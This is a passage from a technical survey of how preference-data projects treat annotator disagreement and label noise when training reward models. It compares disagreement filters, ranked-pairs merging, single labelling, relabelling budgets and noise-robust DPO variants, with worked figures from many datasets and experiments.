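The 40,476 pairs include those with an average of 0, which the team published but did not use to train its reward models. Labels in the multilingual part cluster around 0, while those for general, science and code prompts cluster around −2 and 2, so leaving out the zeros removes a larger share of the multilingual data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, who were supplied by a different company, may have hedged more, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the annotators did hedge more, the training data lost non-English pairs because of their rating habits.

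### Merging conflicting rankings

A project can also combine rankings without discarding any. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write and judge conversations in 35 languages for *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The published settings required three rankings of the replies to a message, though the settings changed during collection. The team merged the rankings using ranked pairs, a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman.

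For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people ranked each one above the other. It then goes through these results from the strongest majority to the weakest, accepting each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Suppose two people rank the replies A > B > C and one ranks them B > A > C. A and B both beat C unanimously, so the method accepts these results first. It then accepts A's two-to-one win over B, which contradicts neither, and the merged ranking is A > B > C.

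This method ranks every set of replies, however much people disagreed. If three people answer A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each reply beats one other by two to one, and the outcome depends only on which of these results the method considers last. The merged ranking looks the same as a unanimous one. The volunteers did remove messages, but for reasons such as spam and hate speech.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, had 24 people judge OpenAssistant replies again while a device tracked their eyes. Three people shared each set of 45 prompts, and each judged 30 of them. The paper's table lists 214 of 652 responses as having unanimous annotations, but this is probably the number of responses that all three people judged, not the number they agreed on. If they chose their prompts independently, all three would have judged about 213 of the 720 responses.

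*Cheems* turns conflicting judgements in its benchmark into ties. Each of the 2,492 prompts has five responses, which different annotators ranked three at a time in five overlapping sets, so half of the ten possible pairs got two judgements and half got one. An algorithm treats each judgement as an arrow from the better response to the worse and merges all the responses in a loop into a tie. The resulting partial rankings contain 17,600 comparisons with a winner, or 71% of the 24,920 that complete rankings would have given. Some of the missing 29% are ties that annotators chose themselves, and some involve garbled responses that they threw out.

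Merging usually discards less data than dropping the whole prompt. A loop among three responses removes only three of the ten pairs. But the algorithm ignores how much evidence supports each arrow. If annotators get every comparison right except that one annotator places the worst response above the best, the loop includes all five responses and the prompt yields no comparisons.

### Choosing annotators, and choosing strong preferences

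Some projects have tried to prevent disagreement instead. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAILOR-CGO, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose which of two replies to a worry about vaccines was better tailored to an opinion the reader held. In the first round, workers agreed on 57.3% of choices. The team invited only the most accurate 8% of workers back for a second round, and agreement rose to 73.2%.

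The second round covered new items, so it was not relabelling. Worker selection, pay and feedback also changed. Pay rose from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, the top quarter of workers earned $100 bonuses, and the team regularly checked the workers' output and sent them comments. The replies also came from larger models than in the first round. Because all of this changed at once, it is unclear how much of the 16-point rise came from choosing better workers.

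The package still compares well with a disagreement filter. If the choices are treated as two-way, although workers could also answer "equal", the equal-difficulty formula gives an error rate of 31% in the first round and 16% in the second. Collecting two first-round labels per item and discarding the disagreements would have reduced the error to about 17%, but would have required 3.5 labels for every item kept. The second-round workers reached that level with one label per item, at roughly 1.6 times the hourly pay before bonuses. The team used the savings by collecting only one label per training item, "to maximize diversity", and three per test item.

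*HPSv3* screened its annotators and then filtered their labels very strictly. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs of images, and would-be annotators had to match them on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The filter required 95% confidence from panels of 9 to 19 annotators. If confidence means the share of votes, the panel had to be unanimous, since 18 votes out of 19 is only 94.7%. Annotators who each err 5% of the time would agree unanimously on 63% of pairs with nine labels and 38% with 19. At a 20% error rate, the figures would be 13% and about 1%. A filter this strict selects heavily for obvious pairs. It did not cover images from the generator Midjourney, for which the team took preferences directly from users on the chat platform Discord.

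A project can also filter by the strength of a single annotator's preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between chatbot responses that differed in their use of remembered facts about the user. The team removed 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or odd behaviour. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Participants did not repeat slight preferences reliably, so the team tested models only on choices marked "much better". This filter needs one label per item plus a small retest, but like a disagreement filter, it removes close comparisons.

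*PairPref* used automated checks to filter its data, and all 1,227 pairs passed them. Each pair describes two situations, and a remembered preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one check, a model saw only the request and the candidate replies, and the team dropped the pair if the model picked the reply that follows the preference more than once in three tries. Two human annotators checked a separate sample of 200 pairs, 107 of which the team had already revised. They agreed with each other on 99.25% of judgements about whether the preference applied, but both confirmed the original labels for only 180 of the 200 pairs. For 16 others, both found that the labels were the wrong way round. All 20 unconfirmed pairs were among the revised ones, so the errors may have come from the revision.

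### Comparing the figures

| Dataset | Labels per item | Treatment of disagreement | Kept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MER 2026*, test set | 3 | Drop unless unanimous; drop ties | 379 of 1,000 | At most 58.7% (calculated) |
| *EmoPrefer* | 3 | Drop unless unanimous | 574 of 1,368 | 59.2% before filtering |
| *HelpSteer2* | 3, or 5 after a wide split | Keep the closest three; drop if over 2 points apart | About 90% at the last step | Kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end |
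| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 3–5 | Same, and drop averages of 0 | 7,118 pairs, about 70% | Kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 3–5 | Same, and one "neither is valid" drops the pair | 40,476 pairs, including averages of 0 | Kappa 0.890 filtered |
| *HPSv3*, main data | 9–19 | Keep above 95% confidence | 1.17 million pairs, including Midjourney data | 80% among artists, on the screening set |
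| *Cheems*, benchmark | 1–2 per pair of responses | Turn conflicts into ties | 71% of possible pairs | – |
| OpenAssistant | 3 rankings | Merge by ranked pairs | All ranked replies | – |
| TAILOR-CGO, test set | 3 | Select and pay annotators better | All | 73.2% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 1 | Screen annotators; test on strong preferences only | 821 of 972 before the strength filter | 68.0% test-retest |
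| *PairPref*, human check | 2 | Report only | 180 of 200 confirmed | 99.25% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the datasets, because some describe the labels before filtering and others describe the labels that remained, and a filter that removes disagreement necessarily raises agreement. The two emotion datasets and *HelpSteer2-Preference* all ended up with three matching labels per item, but the emotion datasets kept about 40% of their items and *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept about 70%. The gap could come from the different tasks or the different rules for handling outliers, and nobody has run both rules on the same labels.

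Few of these papers describe what they discarded. Lian and colleagues do not say whether the 620 samples without consensus had subtler emotions, poorer videos or closer descriptions. Two projects do make some of their rejects available. OpenAssistant published the messages it removed as spam, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes the pairs with an average of 0.

Tests that compare filtered with unfiltered data are also scarce. *Cheems* reports one, which used a reward model trained on human labels to remove inconsistent judgements by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Filtering raised the accuracy of reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels from 77.8% to 83.7% on comparisons for prompts from public datasets, and from 74.3% to 82.1% on those for instructions collected from people. But this filter added information from human annotators, whereas a disagreement filter only removes items. A fair test of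 a disagreement filter would train one model on the surviving items, one on all the items, using majority labels, and one on a random sample the same size as the filtered set.

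## The case for labelling each item once

A project that labels each item once accepts more wrong labels in exchange for more items. This is often a good trade for training data, because the model is fitted to all the labels together and labels on similar items can outvote a wrong one. Suppose that in each of 1,000 items, one of the two responses cites an invented source, and that annotators miss this and choose that response 20% of the time. About 800 labels will still favour the sound response, which is enough to teach the pattern. A second label on one of these items would mostly repeat what the other 999 already show, while a label on a different kind of prompt would teach something new. Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022), in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, describe training itself as a majority vote over similar examples.

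Cost is another reason to label each item once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a single contractor labelled most comparisons in the InstructGPT project "for cost reasons". Single labelling was still the norm years later. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, used a dataset with four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons, but drew one of the four at random to "simulate typical RLHF data collection".

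### How much a noisy label is worth

A label scores +1 if it favours the better response and −1 if it favours the worse one. If annotators err independently with probability e, the average score is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, so an error rate of 20% reduces the average from 1 to 0.6. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting this reduction takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. A label with error rate e is therefore worth about (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one.

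Theory for preference training gives the same exchange rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed DPO when a random share ε of the recorded preferences is the wrong way round. For a model with d parameters and n labels, they proved that the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

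Multiplying n by 1/(1 − 2ε)² cancels the effect of the noise. The proof covers a simplified class of models and a modified training loss. If L is the usual loss for the label as recorded and L′ the loss for the opposite label, the modified loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which on average equals the loss on the true label. Using it requires an estimate of ε. Ordinary DPO makes no such correction, and its performance dropped significantly when Chowdhury and colleagues added a lot of noise, so the exchange rate is probably too kind to very noisy labels in ordinary training. Two later theoretical papers support the general picture. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) extended the 1/√n rate to a more general case, for which the earlier work had proved only a slower one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*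 (2026) found that the same scaling law holds with and without noise in the preferences, provided that the errors are independent.

The table applies the weight to the four procedures from the earlier example, with e = 0.2. The last column anticipates the next subsection.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Weight of each finished item | Weight per label bought | Beats single labels if making an item costs more than |
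|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 80% | 0.36 | 0.36 | – |
| Three labels, majority | 89.6% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.7 labels |
| Third label only on disagreement | 89.6% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.8 labels |
| Two labels, disagreements discarded | 94.1% | 0.78 | 0.26 | 1.1 labels |

By this measure, 10,000 single labels are worth 3,600 error-free ones. Using the same 10,000 labels to label each item twice, and discarding items whose two labels disagree, gives a dataset worth about 2,650. Each item kept is worth more than twice as much as an item with one label, but it takes nearly three labels to produce each kept item.

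If items are free, labelling each item once gives the most weight per label, whatever the error rate e. A single label has weight (1 − 2e)². Keeping only the items on which two annotators agree divides the weight per label by 1 + (1 − 2e)², and taking the majority of three labels gives at most three quarters of the single-label weight. For two-way choices, the single-label weight is easy to estimate because (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. This is roughly kappa. If annotators agree 73% of the time, each label is worth about 0.46 of an error-free label.

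All of this is only illustrative, because it assumes that items are equally hard, that annotators err independently and at the same rate, and that the ten-thousandth item is as informative as the first. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Neither new items nor repeat labels correct a bias that every annotator shares. Errors peculiar to one annotator do average out, but only if other annotators label similar items. In OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) project, which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, five contractors supplied about half the data. If one of them had labelled all the medical questions, the model would have learned that person's habits as its standard for medical answers. A project that buys one label per item should therefore spread each kind of prompt over several annotators.

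### When items are expensive

Let c be the cost of making an item, in units of one label. Single labelling now costs 1 + c per item and the filter costs 2 + c, so the filter overtakes single labels when

$$c > \frac{2(1-2e)^2}{1-(1-2e)^2}$$

At e = 0.2, the filter overtakes single labelling at an item cost of about 1.1, and a three-way majority does so at about 1.7. Buying the third label only when the first two disagree lowers the majority's threshold to about 0.8. This method also beats the filter at any item cost, as long as all items are equally hard. The filter's threshold falls as labels get noisier, from about 1.7 at e = 0.16 to about 0.7 at e = 0.25.

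A cost counts towards c only if labelling the item a second time would not incur it again. The costs of writing the prompt and generating the responses count, but the cost of reading them does not, which matters when the texts are long. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that much of the expense of a comparison came from reading the passage. Relabelling would have doubled that expense. The team instead asked each annotator for up to three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage, and accepted that the labels would be more correlated.

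In WebGPT, a comparison took about ten minutes and a model wrote the answers, so c was probably small unless somebody had to write the question. Annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, which puts the filter's threshold at 1.7 labels, or about 17 minutes. Discarding would have been worthwhile only if writing a question took at least that long.

Labelling more prompts can also be better than judging more responses to each prompt. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) tested this for search engines. With the total number of relevance labels fixed, models ranked the top results better when every query had one labelled passage than when half the queries had two, or a quarter had four. The extra labels were on new passages, so this is only an analogy to labelling the same item repeatedly.

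### What the model, the annotators and the budget change

The weight calculation leaves out the model that learns from the labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* that whether relabelling produces a better classifier depends partly on how flexible the classifier is. In their example, a model learns from noisy labels which people are senior citizens, and the true boundary is age 65. If the model can only choose a single cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely move it, and labelling more people near 65 helps to place it. A model that can divide the ages into any set of regions is more easily misled, because one mislabelled 40-year-old can make it classify other 40-year-olds as senior citizens.

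Lin and colleagues' simulations followed this pattern. With 500 labels from annotators who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression and support vector machines, two relatively rigid methods, did best with one label per item. More flexible methods (decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers) did better with relabelling. They then trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated annotators who were right only 55% of the time. Relabelling did better on five, all of which had at least 100 features, enough for even a rigid method to overfit. Decision trees tended to do better with relabelling across the 12 datasets, but were less accurate than logistic regression.

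Much as with a vote, relabelling helped the classifiers most when annotators were moderately accurate. In simulations with decision trees, votes of up to five or seven people brought the largest gain when annotators were right 65% of the time. With excellent annotators, single labels were strictly better. Very low accuracy is a problem for single labelling, though. At 55%, each label has a weight of only 0.01, so a flexible model may learn almost nothing on a small budget.

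A larger budget solves that problem. With annotators at 75%, relabelling led until the budget reached about 60,000 labels, and single labels led afterwards. At 55% the crossover came much earlier, at about 4,000. Once there are enough correct labels to establish the pattern, the wrong ones matter less, and new items continue to help. (For test sets, which have no training to average out the errors, Lin and colleagues take high accuracy to be essential.)

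Reward models are hard to place on this scale. They are language models with up to billions of parameters and can memorise wrong labels, which favours relabelling. But memorising usually takes several passes over the data, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained its reward models for only one. Reward models are also pretrained, so they do not have to learn what a good summary looks like from the labels alone.

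The training objective also matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) kept the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry reward models did better than ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as the error rate rose. At the error rates implied by typical agreement figures, a project that labels each item once might do better with a classifier.

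### Experiments with a fixed budget

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) made the most direct comparison, using real annotators' labels for four language tasks. Each method used 12,000 labels. The first labelled 12,000 items once each. The second labelled 4,000 items three times each and took the majority label. The third labelled 10,000 items once each, trained a model, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 items whose labels the model fitted worst. The scores below are averages over two or three models, from a small one based on word counts to one with 750 million parameters.

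| Task | One label | Three labels, majority | Targeted relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat the majority vote in all 11 combinations of task and model. The margins were only one or two points, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of targeted relabelling over single labels is less certain, because it was at most 0.7 points and scores varied by about 0.5 to 4.5 points between runs. The choice of items to relabel did matter. When Chen, Yu and Bowman relabelled 1,000 items chosen at random, the mid-sized model scored lower on every task than it had with single labels throughout. On the sentiment task, about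 57% of the labels that the targeted method flagged were wrong.

They also replaced the annotators' errors on that task with random ones. Single labels still scored higher, 56.6 to 55.2. Several methods that correct for noise automatically, without buying more labels, worked about as well as targeted relabelling on the random errors, but not on the real ones. Real mistakes cluster on ambiguous text, and a correction built for random flips handles them less well. The modified DPO loss described above also assumes random flips.

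Other fixed-budget experiments mostly agree. In *Robust Deep Learning from Crowds with Belief Propagation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) divided a fixed number of labels among more or fewer items, using synthetic data and crowdworkers' guesses at the ages of people in photographs. Models learned less well as the number of labels per item rose, whichever algorithm combined the labels. Shimizu and Wakabayashi simulated annotators with average accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90% and compared one label per item with 5, 20 and 50. On three image datasets and two for finding names and terms in text, a single label per item was best in all but one condition, in which the annotators were inaccurate.

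Their sixth dataset is a better guide to reward models, because they classified its film reviews with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The number of labels per item made little difference on this dataset. BERT needed few examples, so extra items helped less, and the gain from adding them was roughly equal to the gain from more accurate labels. This weakens the case for labelling more items once each, but doesn't reverse it. Two of the models in *Clean or Annotate* were also pretrained, and both still did better with single labels.

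Shimizu and Wakabayashi also found that a larger budget improved the results of relabelling compared with labelling new items, the opposite of the trend in Lin and colleagues' simulations. The two results can both be right. A flexible model with very little data may overfit the noise, so cleaner labels help first. A model that copes with noise gains most from extra items when it has few, and eventually gains almost nothing from more. A project can check which case applies by training on half of its data and then on all of it. If the score has stopped rising, new items of the same kind would add little.

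None of these experiments used preference data. The summarisation team did try leaving out unreliable preference labels, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and excluding the annotators who agreed least with others did not help. We would expect this from the weight, since any label that is right more than half the time carries some information. However, the labels were already paid for, so the test shows the effect of discarding them, not what a second label would have added.

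*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) draws the opposite lesson, that "quality beats volume". It reports that a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 carefully curated pairs, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. But the two models came from different projects with different data, and the comparison did not hold the label budget fixed. Although the result is good evidence that careful curation can work, it is only weak evidence about whether to label an item once or three times.

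### Estimating the noise without relabelling everything

A dataset with one label per item contains no disagreements between annotators, so it gives no direct indication of how many labels are wrong. The standard statistical method for rating annotators alternates between estimating the right answers by a vote and scoring each annotator against those answers. It fails completely with one label per item, because each item's only label decides its vote and every annotator gets a perfect score.

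In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) use a trained model's predictions in place of a second label for each item. Their method first trains a model on the raw labels, then compares each annotator's labels with the model's predictions to estimate how often that annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then retrains the model, giving less weight to labels from unreliable annotators. If some annotators are always right and others click at random, the model's predictions will match the first group's labels much more often, even though it was trained on both. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. Each annotator has to label many items for the comparison to work, and the method will miss errors that all annotators share because the model learns them too.

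Khetan and colleagues proved that, for two-way classification with a fixed total number of labels, labelling each item once is best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The threshold comes from an upper limit on the model's error, so single labels can still be best when annotators are less accurate. Annotators who are right 82.5% of the time would agree with each other 71% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, just above that level. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with researchers about 63% of the time and were probably below it.

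In experiments, the method did best with single labels even at much lower accuracies. In one test on images of ten kinds of object, four fifths of the simulated annotators answered at random, so only about 28% of labels were right. Single labels were still the best use of the budget with the new method, while a standard method improved as the number of labels per item rose from one to five. That much noise would be more harmful in preference data, because all the errors on a two-way choice fall on the same wrong answer. With ten options, random answers are spread across the choices and the right one remains the most common. Single labels also did best when real crowdworkers labelled objects in photographs, in a test that varied the number of labels per image from one to seven within a budget of 35,000 labels.

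Most preference projects use a simpler solution and relabel a small sample. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had five people answer each query in a 5% sample. If each of the other queries had one label, this increased the total number of labels by 20%. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI shared about 5% of tasks between ten annotators. The WebGPT researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. At ten minutes per comparison, that was about 17 hours' work per person.

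A smaller sample is enough to estimate the average error rate. If a project with 10,000 labels uses 500 of them to label 500 items a second time, and annotators agree on 73% of those items, the true agreement rate is probably within 4 points of 73%. The equal-difficulty formula then gives an error rate of 16%, give or take 3 points. Rating individual annotators takes more repeated labels. With 40 annotators, each would have only 25 shared items, and each person's agreement rate would be uncertain by about plus or minus 17 points. In the summarisation project, 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, and the team used the disagreements to assess annotators and give them feedback.

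## The case for fewer, more consistent labels

One argument for collecting a single label per item is that the model learns from each new item. This advantage shrinks as a dataset grows, because new items increasingly resemble old ones. A second label on an existing item still helps outvote errors, and the project doesn't have to create another item to get it.

### When a second label beats a new item

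Ipeirotis and colleagues simulated this choice, extending a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis. They hid the correct labels of eight public datasets. Each label a method acquired was correct with probability p. They trained decision trees on the acquired labels, tested them on held-out items with correct labels, and repeated each experiment 50 times.

Relabelling existing items worked better in some conditions, and labelling new ones worked better in others. On a mushroom dataset, with annotators right 60% of the time and 100 items already labelled, relabelling those 100 items improved the model more than labelling new ones. With annotators right 80% of the time and only 50 items, labelling new items was better, because repeated votes soon made all 50 labels correct, and 50 correct labels were too few to learn the task from. Relabelling is worthwhile once the learning curve has flattened,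 so that extra items add little.

In another test on the same data, items were free and annotators were again right 60% of the time. Ten labels per item still beat one, although the weight formula from the previous section predicts the opposite. The formula gives a single label a weight of 0.04 and a ten-way vote a weight of about 0.22, or only 0.022 per label. The likely reason for the mismatch is overfitting, which the formula leaves out. Overfitting also favoured relabelling for Lin and colleagues' decision trees.

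Including the cost of items strengthened the case for relabelling. When an item cost three times as much to make as to label once, five labels per item beat one on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the eighth. The advantage grew as items became more expensive. But annotator accuracy of 60% is a very favourable setting for relabelling. Two such annotators would agree on only 52% of two-way choices, and most preference projects report agreement well above that.

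Choosing which items to relabel improved the results further. The combined method described earlier scored 0.825 on average, compared with 0.789 using only the uncertainty in the votes and 0.809 using only a trained model's uncertainty. The model had to be trained on the same noisy labels it was checking, so that correcting a wrong label removed its uncertainty around that label and the next label was bought for a different item. A model trained on perfect labels worked less well because it kept choosing the same few difficult items, whatever their labels were.

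The gain from targeting was much smaller with the real annotators in *Clean or Annotate*.

### Ranking the same responses five times

In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) tested a consistency filter on rankings by an AI judge. Devine sampled up to 100 user prompts per language and collected responses from seven models, including GPT-4. Removing failed responses and rankings left 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. GPT-4 ranked the seven responses to each prompt five times. Devine shuffled the responses before each round, and also the order in which GPT-4 had to comment on them.

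The rankings were unstable. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five rounds, and only 20.2% of the bottom ones came last in all five. Devine then calculated Kendall's W for each prompt and trained separate models on all the prompts and on the most consistent 75%, 50% and 25%. For each prompt, the response with the best total over the five rankings became the preferred response, and the one with the worst total became the rejected response. Devine started from a multilingual chat model with 8 billion parameters and trained it with ORPO, which learns directly from such pairs, as DPO does.

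MT-Bench is a set of chat questions. Devine used it in six languages and had GPT-4 Turbo grade the answers out of 10. Belebele is a multiple-choice reading test that needs no AI grader, and Devine used it in 12 languages.

| Training data | Prompts | Mean MT-Bench score | Mean Belebele accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All prompts | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
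| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |
| Random half | about 1,350 | 7.47 | – |

The comparison with the random half is the best evidence for the filter. The two training sets were the same size, and training on the consistent half gave higher scores in all six languages, by between 0.26 and 0.67 points. The advantage over the full dataset is less certain. It averages 0.20 points, and German and Russian account for 86% of it. The full dataset gave a slightly higher score in French and the same score in English. Devine describes the differences as relatively small.

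The Belebele scores are harder to interpret. Training on the full dataset lowered the model's score by 13 points, and removing the least consistent quarter of the data restored nearly all of them. But the 50% set did worse than both the larger and the smaller filtered sets. If inconsistent labels alone caused the loss, the score should have recovered steadily. Some of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs, and Devine reports only one result per training set.

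The experiment also tests less than its title suggests. The model trained on all prompts also used totals from five rankings, so the comparison shows the effect of discarding prompts, not the effect of ranking them again. Ranking 2,714 prompts five times took 13,570 rankings, so a test of relabelling would need a comparison model trained on 13,570 prompts ranked once each, or on somewhat fewer, since every new prompt also needs seven new responses.

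The filter also changed the language mix. The most consistent half included 29% of the Spanish prompts and 43% of the English ones, but 65% of the Vietnamese and 73% of the Greek. The most consistent quarter included 16 of 97 English prompts and 39 of 86 Vietnamese ones, and 13 of the 62 languages disappeared. The seven models may differ more in quality in some languages, which would make their responses easier to rank. But this shift doesn't obviously explain the better scores, because the six MT-Bench languages made up 21% of the full dataset and only 15% of the smallest set. The filtered models therefore trained on proportionally less data in the test's languages.

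In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote some of the responses and ranked all of them, putting its own first more often than any other model's. A later version of GPT-4 graded the chat test, so higher scores could mean that the trained model had moved closer to GPT-4's preferences. But imitating GPT-4 alone was not enough. When Devine used GPT-4's response as the preferred one and GPT-3.5's as the rejected one for every prompt, the mean score was only 7.57.

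### How much damage wrong labels do

Researchers can also measure the value of reliability by corrupting labels on purpose. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and chat. They treated a large reward model's judgements as correct, reversed a chosen share of them, and trained smaller language models on the resulting labels with DPO. They counted how often each model's output after DPO beat its output before.

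When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% error but did harm at 50%. The weight formula follows a similar pattern. Going from 10% to 20% error removes 44% of a label's weight, while going from 35% to 45% removes 89%.

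Most preference datasets appear to be on the flatter part of that curve. In the simplest earlier example, a two-label filter reduced the error rate from 20% to about 6%. Based on Gao and colleagues' figures, that should add less than 14 points to the win rate, before subtracting the loss from having a third as many items.

Average accuracy can hide the damage done by reversed labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed, although their predictions moved closer to 50–50. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes a model that learns which texts express similar preferences. Reversing 30% of its 750 training examples lowered accuracy only from 68.6% to 67.8% on ordinary test cases, but from 80.0% to 64.1% on hard cases, in which the wrong choice resembled the right one in meaning but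 took the opposite stance.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar contrast in reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reversing 10% of labels lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed. A larger model's gap halved when 33% were reversed.

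A smaller gap can be the correct result of noisy labels. If 16% of labels are reversed at random, a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model should become less confident, shrinking a true score gap of 2 to about 1.1 while keeping the better response ahead. The more worrying result came when Wu used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. As corruption increased, the chosen responses scored lower on the uncorrupted model. At 50% corruption, the choices were no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a project that tracked only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

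These percentages also exclude errors already in the data. If a share e of the original labels is wrong and a researcher reverses a random share f, the new error rate is e + f − 2ef. With e = 0.25, roughly the rate implied by Anthropic's agreement figure, reversing a random 16% of the labels raises the error rate to 33%.

### Cleaning labels without buying more

A project can reduce the effect of label errors without relabeling. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each recorded label with the current preference of the model being trained. If the two agree, the method trains mainly on the recorded label. If they clearly conflict, it trains mainly on the opposite label. If the model has no clear preference, the method discourages a strong one. Training starts with ordinary DPO because an untrained model's preferences are a poor check on the labels.

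As the share of reversed labels rose from 5% to 30%, the win rate of PLC-DPO against an ordinary DPO model trained on the unreversed data fell only from 67% to 62%. The win rate of rDPO, another DPO variant, fell from 49% to 27%. Each figure comes from 80 questions and is uncertain by about 11 points, much less than the 35-point difference between the methods with 30% of labels reversed. Part of the harm from wrong labels therefore depends on the training method. The risk of using a model to check its own training data is that it will confirm its own mistakes. With 20% of labels reversed, PLC-DPO gave a reversed pair a stronger signal for correction than an unreversed pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

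Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. The best was a committee of six reward models. Removing the pairs on which most of the committee contradicted the label raised the trained model's average reward on all four datasets. Keeping those pairs and reversing their labels lowered it on three. One reason is that many of the suspect pairs had vague prompts or two poor responses, which a reversed label can't repair. (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) does report better reward models after reversing the labels on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences, so removal may not always be best.)

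Yeh and Li found that the best removal rate was between 20% and 30% for two methods that needed a fixed rate, though it varied between datasets. They conclude that smaller, cleaner datasets can beat larger, noisier ones. Some of that benefit may have little to do with labels. Keeping only the 6,000 prompts that covered the most topics and tasks, without checking any labels, also clearly raised the average reward on two datasets. The average reward stayed almost the same on the third dataset and fell on the fourth.

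Gao and colleagues also tried a filter, keeping only pairs whose responses their reference reward model scored as clearly different in quality. It improved the trained models when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. A much stricter version made the models worse. When errors were spread evenly, the filter did not help, because clear pairs were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. A disagreement filter avoids this weakness because it can catch a random error on a clear pair.

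### Cheap labels, good labels or both

A project can buy fewer labels from a better source instead of repeating cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using binary questions with known answers. Their good labels were the correct answers, at a notional price of $1 each. The weak labels came from a small language model and cost $0.10 each. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

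| Budget | Share of labels that should be weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a very small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because a few dozen good ones were not enough to learn the task from. A mixture worked best on medium budgets, and only good labels on large ones. At $257, weak labels made up 90% of the best mixture, but they were so cheap that slightly more than half the money went to good labels. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money went to weak labels.

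In Lin and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, single noisy labels overtook relabelling as the budget grew. The kind of error probably explains the difference. Lin and colleagues simulated random mistakes, which average out over enough items. Mallen and Belrose's weak labels all came from one model, which is likely to make the same mistake on similar questions. Training the larger model on more of those labels would make it imitate the mistakes more closely.

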